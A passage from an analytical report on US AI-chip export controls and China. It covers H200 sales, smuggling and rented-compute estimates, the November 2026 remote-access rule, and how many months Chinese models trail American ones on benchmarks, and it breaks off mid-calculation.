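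A shortage of inference chips is more serious, because the company can't pay to end it. If a developer that uses half its compute for inference loses three-quarters of those chips and can't replace them, the effect on that half of its work is the same as a fourfold price, and the delay is about eight months. Serving customers makes the shortage worse, because the chips they use can't generate attempts for reinforcement learning at the same time. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends may not even cover its paying users if most of them choose V4-Pro. The claim that export controls only raise the cost of inference is therefore close to true for a rich company that can buy enough chips, but wrong for one that can't get them.

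### Forecasts of large sales

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so a Chinese buyer upgrading from the H20 benefits mostly in training models.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire forecast the effect of selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. China would get more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, more than most analysts expected, to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 2026 chips equally, each could build a data centre with 750,000 of them, almost three times as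 powerful as the largest then operating. Colossus 2 has since overtaken that.

McGuire assumes sales of 3 million H200s, about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 computing power. McGuire justifies this by comparing that share with the 20% to 25% of revenue that Nvidia earned in China before the controls. The figure is a reasonable guess at what Chinese companies would buy if the U.S. and Chinese governments let them.

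IFP had made a similar forecast in October 2025 for the B30A, which would have been a bigger concession. The chip was to have half the speed of a B300 at about half the price, and IFP estimated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. The controls would have become a small cost penalty. IFP then calculated how many times more AI computing power the United States would acquire than China in 2026:

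| What happens to US chips | US lead if factories make extra chips for China | US lead if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| No sales, 4% smuggled | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Every US chip company sells heavily to China | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

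The middle column assumes that supply can grow to meet Chinese orders, while the last column assumes that every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. The calculation also assumes that American companies make 26.1 million H100e in 2026, that the United States gets three-quarters of whatever doesn't go to China, and that China makes about 0.63 million. The extreme scenarios depend on companies like Google selling chips that they normally only rent out, which was never likely.

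The same method works for the H200. If China buys *n* million of them and supply can't grow, the US lead is

0.75 × (26.1 − *n*) / (0.63 + *n*)

With McGuire's 3 million chips, the lead falls from 31 times to about 5. Epoch AI's later estimates of both American and Chinese production are higher than IFP's, so the exact ratios are out of date, but the drop would still be steep with the newer numbers.

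### What was delivered

Nvidia delivered very few chips, and the US licences allowed fewer from the start than McGuire's scenario assumed. *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu) reports that ten approved companies could each buy up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 in total. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports a limit of about 100,000 each and says most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

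Beijing was the bigger obstacle to H200 sales. In January 2026 it instructed agents to block H200 imports, according to Kumar and Sahu, and officials told companies not to buy the chips unless they had to. On 22 April Lutnick said that Nvidia hadn't sold any, because "the Chinese central government has not let them buy the chips". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American licensing seems to have held sales back less by then, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve exports faster.

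By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation, about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. At the $40,000 to $55,000 that an H200 reportedly cost in 2025, those sales would amount to 44,000 to 60,000 chips. In mid-November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments.

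With 50,000 chips, the formula above gives a US lead of about 29 times, down from 31. A single company with 10,000 H200s would need a year to complete the 10<sup>26</sup> run, though the chips would be very useful for experiments and post-training.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who say about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong. They would be worth at least $24 billion, ten times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter. Either Nvidia hasn't counted most of these chips as sales to China, or the number is too high. If they exist and Beijing lets them in, they would add about 70% to the computing power that Huawei is making in 2026 and cut the US lead in the formula to about 15-fold.

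### What Beijing wants

McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get a better offer from Washington. IFP also took that possibility seriously, and expected the restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink if Beijing cared about keeping up in AI. The negotiating explanation looked right in December 2025, when Trump approved the H200, but Beijing then blocked that chip as well. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but because it turned down most sales of a chip its companies badly want, it probably has another goal too.

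Beijing's more likely aim is to protect Chinese chipmakers while giving up as little AI capability as possible. According to a July report in The Information, relayed by Reuters, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Beijing wanted them to put Chinese processors first for inference. This is a sensible way to ration American chips, because Huawei's chips lag furthest behind in training. It also reserves the inference market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals, who need customers to pay for expansion. Since generating attempts for reinforcement learning is part of training a model, a company could presumably use its H200s for that too.

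Beijing's limit on imports makes chips scarce and so raises their price for Chinese companies, much as an American limit does. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang has argued for years that the United States should keep selling chips to China. He called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an April 2026 interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports his fuller argument that licensed sales preserve American influence and restrictions give Huawei a protected market. Amodei, who like Huang has a commercial interest in the outcome, opposes selling China powerful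 chips or the machines to make them.

Kumar and Sahu report that China made less than 10% of its own AI chips in 2020 and 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%. These figures are consistent with Huang's account, but they don't show that American rules caused the whole shift, since for part of 2025 Beijing was turning away chips that Washington had approved. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that after Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, following an 11-day absence, the state-backed *Global Times* warned readers not to expect looser controls and repeated the call for self-reliance.

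IFP responds to Huang that Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the gap Nvidia leaves, so keeping Nvidia out wins Huawei few extra sales in the short run. It adds that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips by decree, whatever Nvidia offers. Events since then support both points, as Huawei has more orders than it can fill and Beijing has steered inference towards domestic chips. Huang's argument is stronger in the long run, because high prices and guaranteed customers help pay for new Chinese factories. IFP would address this by tightening controls on chipmaking tools, especially the older DUV machines that China can still buy.

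Chinese companies are still keen to buy Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

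## Smuggled chips, rented data centres and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies get much more American computing power than Nvidia's licensed sales account for. They run smuggled Nvidia chips at home and rent others in data centres abroad, which was legal until November 2026. By ChinaTalk's count, these two sources provided about half of China's AI compute at the start of 2026. Chinese developers have therefore never had to work under fully enforced controls, so the models they have released so far are not evidence of how well they would do under them.

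### Smuggled chips

Smugglers brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI combined a calculation of chips leaving legal channels with one of chips on sale in China.

The first calculation starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100e of missing or diverted chips. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing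 50,000 amount to 111,000 H100e, and it isn't clear how many of them reached China, if any.

A rough calculation using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. Adding the smaller cases gives 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after a 20% reduction for inaccurate reports. The total then depends on what share of smuggling is discovered.

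| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% (Epoch AI's median) | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000 for this calculation, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which is a guess based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

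The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips and some with thousands. Epoch AI assumes most sold between 200 and 12,000 a year, which gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an even wider range.

Other estimates are similar, but the agreement is weak evidence because they share data and methods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its second calculation on the CNAS method. These estimates also change a lot with each new case. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

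Public records directly confirm very little of this. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese procurement records, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth $12 billion at the Supermicro price of about $17,700 per H100e, about a thousand times the value of those shipments. C4ADS counted only chips that the records name explicitly and considers its total almost certainly too low.

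Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. According to Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries' data, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the same price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, since customs services often disagree about the value or origin of goods. Many of the chips behind the gap may also appear in the indictments, so the 180,000 shouldn't be added to the other estimates.

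### Rented chips

A Chinese company couldn't import B300 chips, but it could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. According to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that its export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers, and none would tell it. It estimates the total at 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, the largest of which Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones.

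King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022, then subtracted chips that belong to companies without a cloud business, chips sold to China and chips that American AI developers use. Chinese companies would have to rent every remaining chip to reach that limit. The lower limit adds up deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

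*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute. It doesn't explain how Wang got the figure, which is close to ChinaTalk's 36%. It also cites a projection by IFP, made before the new rule, that rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That would be about a third of China's total, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). These figures imply a total of more than 8 million H100e, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's output of under 1 million a year unless China also gets far more foreign chips.

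Chinese companies can probably use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training, the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same data centre, and a developer in Beijing only has to send the code and the training data there. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are likely a bigger obstacle. US officials thought the chips were useful for training. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping how Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips overseas after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe, mainly for inference, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

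### China's total compute

The table adds up ChinaTalk's four estimates and compares them with the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share of China's total | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% | 2.3% |
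| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% | 4.5% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% | 5.1% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% | 14% |

With Epoch AI's median for smuggling, the total would be about 3.1 million, or 15% of the world's compute.

Other published shares are lower because they exclude some chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's 10% estimate from customs records covers only chips located in China. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar share, 9%, when rented chips are excluded.

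Two rough checks support the total. In a separate article, ChinaTalk estimated the compute China would need to train and run its models and also got 2.8 million H100e, though the author admits to a lot of guessing. A reader of the first article cited a figure from a Chinese government speech of 1.59 million petaflops for the country's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with 1.8 million in the table for chips inside China.

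China's share has probably fallen since then, because Nvidia's 2026 output exceeds the world's stock at the end of 2025 and is about 20 times what all Chinese chipmakers combined are making.

If the controls had stopped all smuggling and covered renting from the start, China's total in the table would be 1.48 million H100e lower, and its share of the world's compute would be 7% instead of 14%. The earlier formula for a follower's delay implies that halving a developer's compute puts it about six months further behind if algorithms improve fourfold a year, or nine months if they improve 2.5-fold. The effect on training would probably be larger than this, because the smuggled and rented chips include Nvidia's newest, which are much better for training than anything else Chinese companies have.

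Gaps in the controls account for much of even the remaining 7%. A third of the legal purchases were A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold in the year before BIS closed the gap in its 2022 rule. About 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips are Huawei's Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, many of which contain dies that TSMC made for shell companies and memory that Huawei stockpiled before the HBM control. Subtracting all these chips somewhat overstates what Chinese companies would have lost without the gaps, because they would have looked for substitutes.

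### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule covers renting for the first time. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The same applies to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

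12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or a little over 200 B300s, which would fill about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

This threshold allows experiments and a modest inference service but rules out frontier training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 760 H100s would take about 13 years under the assumptions used earlier, and a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take about five months. The rented clusters that ChinaTalk counted total more than 1,300 times the threshold, so most of that compute is probably in data centres that now need a licence.

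The other main provisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and Morrison Foerster, are:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Oracle can therefore still ship chips to its own site in Johor, but not to serve ByteDance above the threshold without a licence.
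- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received the chips.
- Recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, are exempt.

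BIS will decide applications case by case and is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the rule could still change.

### What companies have said and what analysts expect

Two of China's largest technology companies commented on the rule within days. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on 18 November that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the next versions of its Hunyuan model. He said it made no difference when a company had started leasing or building capacity abroad. The next day Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres, though it was still assessing the effects. Neither gave a number or a date. The rule gives executives a convenient excuse for a late model, but those at listed companies also have good reason not to exaggerate bad news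 to shareholders.

Some lenders and suppliers have already acted. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The loan would have bought at most 12,000 B300s at $40,000 each, more than 50 times the threshold. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank, says that at least two companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips have paused shipments to South-East Asia.

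The stronger statements are forecasts. Ho expects the development and release of new models to slow significantly, and the problem to worsen over the coming months. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will cope best because they invested early in data centres at home, while Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals. James Chai, of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Associated Press that the rule cuts off a huge part of Chinese companies' compute. Unnamed people who know Moonshot forecast a year or more between its major releases.

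Renters were already under pressure before the rule took effect, so some of the effects that companies now attribute to it may have started earlier. Ten days before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was already imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its partners and that B300 racks had reached $2.8 million on the black market.

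### Doubts about enforcement

The main doubt concerns chips already abroad. BIS can't remove them, and an operator that ignores the 90-day deadline risks only its future supply. That threat is serious for a company planning to buy Nvidia's next generation, but weak for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

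BIS also has to rely on data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners. The exemption for recommender systems makes enforcement harder, because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. ByteDance, the largest known renter, has a very large recommendation business.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS therefore has to enforce a rule that others in government wanted more.

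The week before, the Treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a quarrel with Beijing (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Commerce had opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, and the criminal case was still unresolved in November 2026. A future trade deal could also soften the rule or lead to generous licensing. The House has passed a bill that would make controls on remote access harder to reverse by writing them into law, but the Senate has not.

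Finally, losing rented compute makes smuggling more profitable. While Washington was blocking the H20 in 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months, by the *Financial Times*' count. But they couldn't quickly replace what Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e in 2025, and at that pace supplying a million would take about two years. The new licences for Malaysia and Singapore should also make smuggling harder.

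### Faster Chinese chipmaking

Many commentators expect the rule to push China towards making its own chips. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China has learned not to depend on the goodwill of American executives. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expect Chinese developers to have fewer chips in the short term and Beijing to have more reason to develop its own.

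This is plausible over five or ten years, but manufacturing capacity, not motivation, limits Chinese chip output today. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips, according to Ho. Replacing a million rented H100e would take more than Huawei's entire 2026 production. Until SMIC and CXMT can expand, extra demand will mostly raise prices for the same chips. Over time, it should also improve the chips' software, because Chinese companies that once preferred to rent from Nvidia's customers will now have to help Huawei fix that software.

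### Signs of a capability effect

Four things should help show over the next year whether the rule only raises costs or also imposes a quantity limit that holds back Chinese models.

| Measure | If the rule only raises costs | If it limits capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and rental prices for Chinese buyers | Rise, but buyers still get the chips | Rise, and buyers still have to wait or go without |
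| Largest Chinese pre-training runs | Keep growing | Stop growing or shrink |
| Time between major releases | Stays about the same | Lengthens most at companies that rented abroad |
| Gap to the best American models | Stays about the same | Widens from the second half of 2027 |

Prices alone can't show whether the controls limit capability or only raise costs, since they rise in both cases. Whether BIS grants licences to existing data centres by 17 February matters more. If it grants most of them, Chinese companies will lose little compute, and a stable gap to American models won't be evidence of what a strict rule would do.

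The gap will also take time to change. Developers can keep using their rented chips until February, and by then they will have done most of the training for models released in the spring. By the same formula, losing all rented compute without replacing it would delay an average Chinese developer by about four to six months. Releases often slip by that much for other reasons, so a single late model would be weak evidence that the rule caused the delay.

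Comparing companies would help isolate the rule's effect. DeepSeek's Ascend chips are in China, and the cluster of Chinese chips that Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0 presumably is too, while Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent rely more on foreign data centres. If the companies that rely more on foreign data centres slow down much more than the others, the rule is the likely cause. The successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3 will be an early test. On Moonshot's usual schedule, it would come out around January 2027, while the pessimistic forecast implies July or later. The comparison may understate the effect, because companies that lose access abroad will compete for chips in China and leave fewer for everyone else.

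American developers are also tightening their safeguards against distillation, which could slow Chinese companies at the same time. The size of pre-training runs is therefore the clearest of the four measures, because it depends directly on chips and much less on access to other companies' models. Chinese developers often publish the parameter and training token counts needed to estimate it. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Kimi K3 perhaps twice that. A Chinese run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2027 would be strong evidence that the rule had not yet limited the size of Chinese training runs.

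## How far Chinese models trail: the record of releases

If export controls lower the capability ceiling, the best Chinese model at any given date should be weaker than the best American one. The record of releases fits this, since the leading Chinese models of 2026 came out four to eight months after American models that did about as well on broad tests. But smaller budgets and slower access to new research also lengthen the lag, while training on American models' outputs shortens it. A rough calculation suggests that the controls cause less than half of the lag.

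### Measuring the lag in months

To measure the lag, an analyst finds the date on which American developers first reached the level of the newest Chinese model. This needs a common scale, because benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) vary in difficulty and few models have results on all of them. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, a method from the statistics of exams. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

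*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*θ* − *d*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the model's general capability, *d* is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and *k* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all the published results at once, so it gets a *θ* for each model even if two models never took the same test.

As of early 2026, every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, just above the 144.0 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released four months earlier. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, and two strong Chinese models from the end of that year, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, still scored below it.

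These lags are less precise than they look. Qwen3's score has a confidence interval of 141.9 to 148.4. The American frontier rose about 10.6 points a year, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 160 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so Qwen3's lag could be nearly four months shorter or longer. The index also has no baseline from before the controls began in October 2022, so we can't use it to estimate how far Chinese models would have trailed without them.

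In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's 2025 models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In November 2025 CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five areas and found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before DeepSeek released V4-Pro.

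CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, the agency that writes the export rules, so CAISI has some incentive to find that America leads. Its figure is close to the average from Epoch AI, which has no such tie.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, led many people to think the lag had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the visible part of a website. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models, scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

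The size of the lag depends heavily on the benchmark. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares K3 with American models on two indices. K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, where its estimated score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding tasks, and Moonshot's K3 is strong at both. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks has a similar slant. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But the list had no tests of cybersecurity or very long texts, and little advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

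K3 did even worse on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by the British and American governments' testing institutes. In one, each model tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released the month before K3. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an earlier British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

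| Measure | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI's benchmarks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| ECI, scaling01's estimate | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines fitted by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | Kimi K3 | 2.9 |

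K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the American frontier, has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs nearly as much to use as its American rivals. Artificial Analysis found that an average task on its index cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese companies also sell much cheaper models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which cost $0.04 for an average task.

In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 55. Opus 5.5 had 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. (Scores from July and October aren't comparable, as the index seems to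 have become harder in between.)

By this index, K3.1 Pro was ahead of most American models on sale that month. But the index placed K3 three to four months closer to the frontier than the ECI did, so K3.1 Pro was probably still a few months behind on a broader set of tests. Hacking tests won't settle the question because, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's parameters. A poor result might reflect that choice instead of weaker general ability.

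K3.1 Pro's gains came from post-training, which the controls hinder less than pre-training, so Chinese developers can probably still make progress there.

### Why percentages look smaller than months

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look tiny. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Stanford University's yearly AI Index put the American lead at 1.7% in February 2025.

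The Stanford figure compares ratings on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. If the best American model has a rating of 1,400 and the best Chinese one 1,376, the gap is 1.7%, and the American model wins 53% of the votes. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink the gap to 1% without changing the predicted vote share. Arena's voters also mostly judge short answers, in which strong models are hard to tell apart.

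The same thing happens with the ECI. K3's 155.5 is 2.8% below Fable 5's 160, but the frontier improved only 27% in the more than three years from GPT-4 to Fable 5. At the frontier's average pace, 4.5 points take about five months.

Percentage gaps also shrink on tests with a maximum score, because strong models all score close to it. If one model solves 95% of the tasks and another 90%, the gap is five points, but the weaker model fails twice as often. Months are the better unit for policymakers, who mostly want to know how long the United States has before China reaches the same capability.

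### American models that nobody can buy

The lag in months is also biased, because it is usually measured from the day a company releases a model. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the company released it to a limited group on 7 April. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, slightly above the later Fable 5.

Mythos doesn't affect the estimate of K3's lag, because K3 scored well below it and is compared with older models. But release dates would greatly understate the lag of a Chinese model that reached the American frontier. If K3 had scored 160, it would have been five weeks behind Fable 5 but nearly five months behind the first known use of Mythos inside Anthropic. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but scaling01 argues that American developers do more safety testing, which could add a month to the true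 lag.

A forward-looking measure, which estimates when China will match today's best American model, avoids some of this. Extending the trend lines, scaling01 expects Chinese models to reach Mythos's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That is roughly twice K3's backward-looking lag, partly because Mythos was far above the previous trend.

### A formula for the lag

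The delay formula used earlier for DeepSeek connects these lags to computing power. Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the leader's effective compute grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*, and the follower always has 1/*R* as much, the lag in years is

*L* = ln(*R*) / *g*

Amodei guesses that algorithms give a fourfold gain each year. If developers also tripled their computing power each year, growth would be twelvefold a year, so *g* = ln(12), or about 2.48.

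The logarithm makes it possible to divide the lag among its causes. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates from public reports that Chinese companies spent about four times less on AI chips than American ones in 2025. It also tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these give *R* = 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, and

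*L* = (ln 4 + ln 1.6) / 2.48 = (1.39 + 0.47) / 2.48 ≈ 0.75 years

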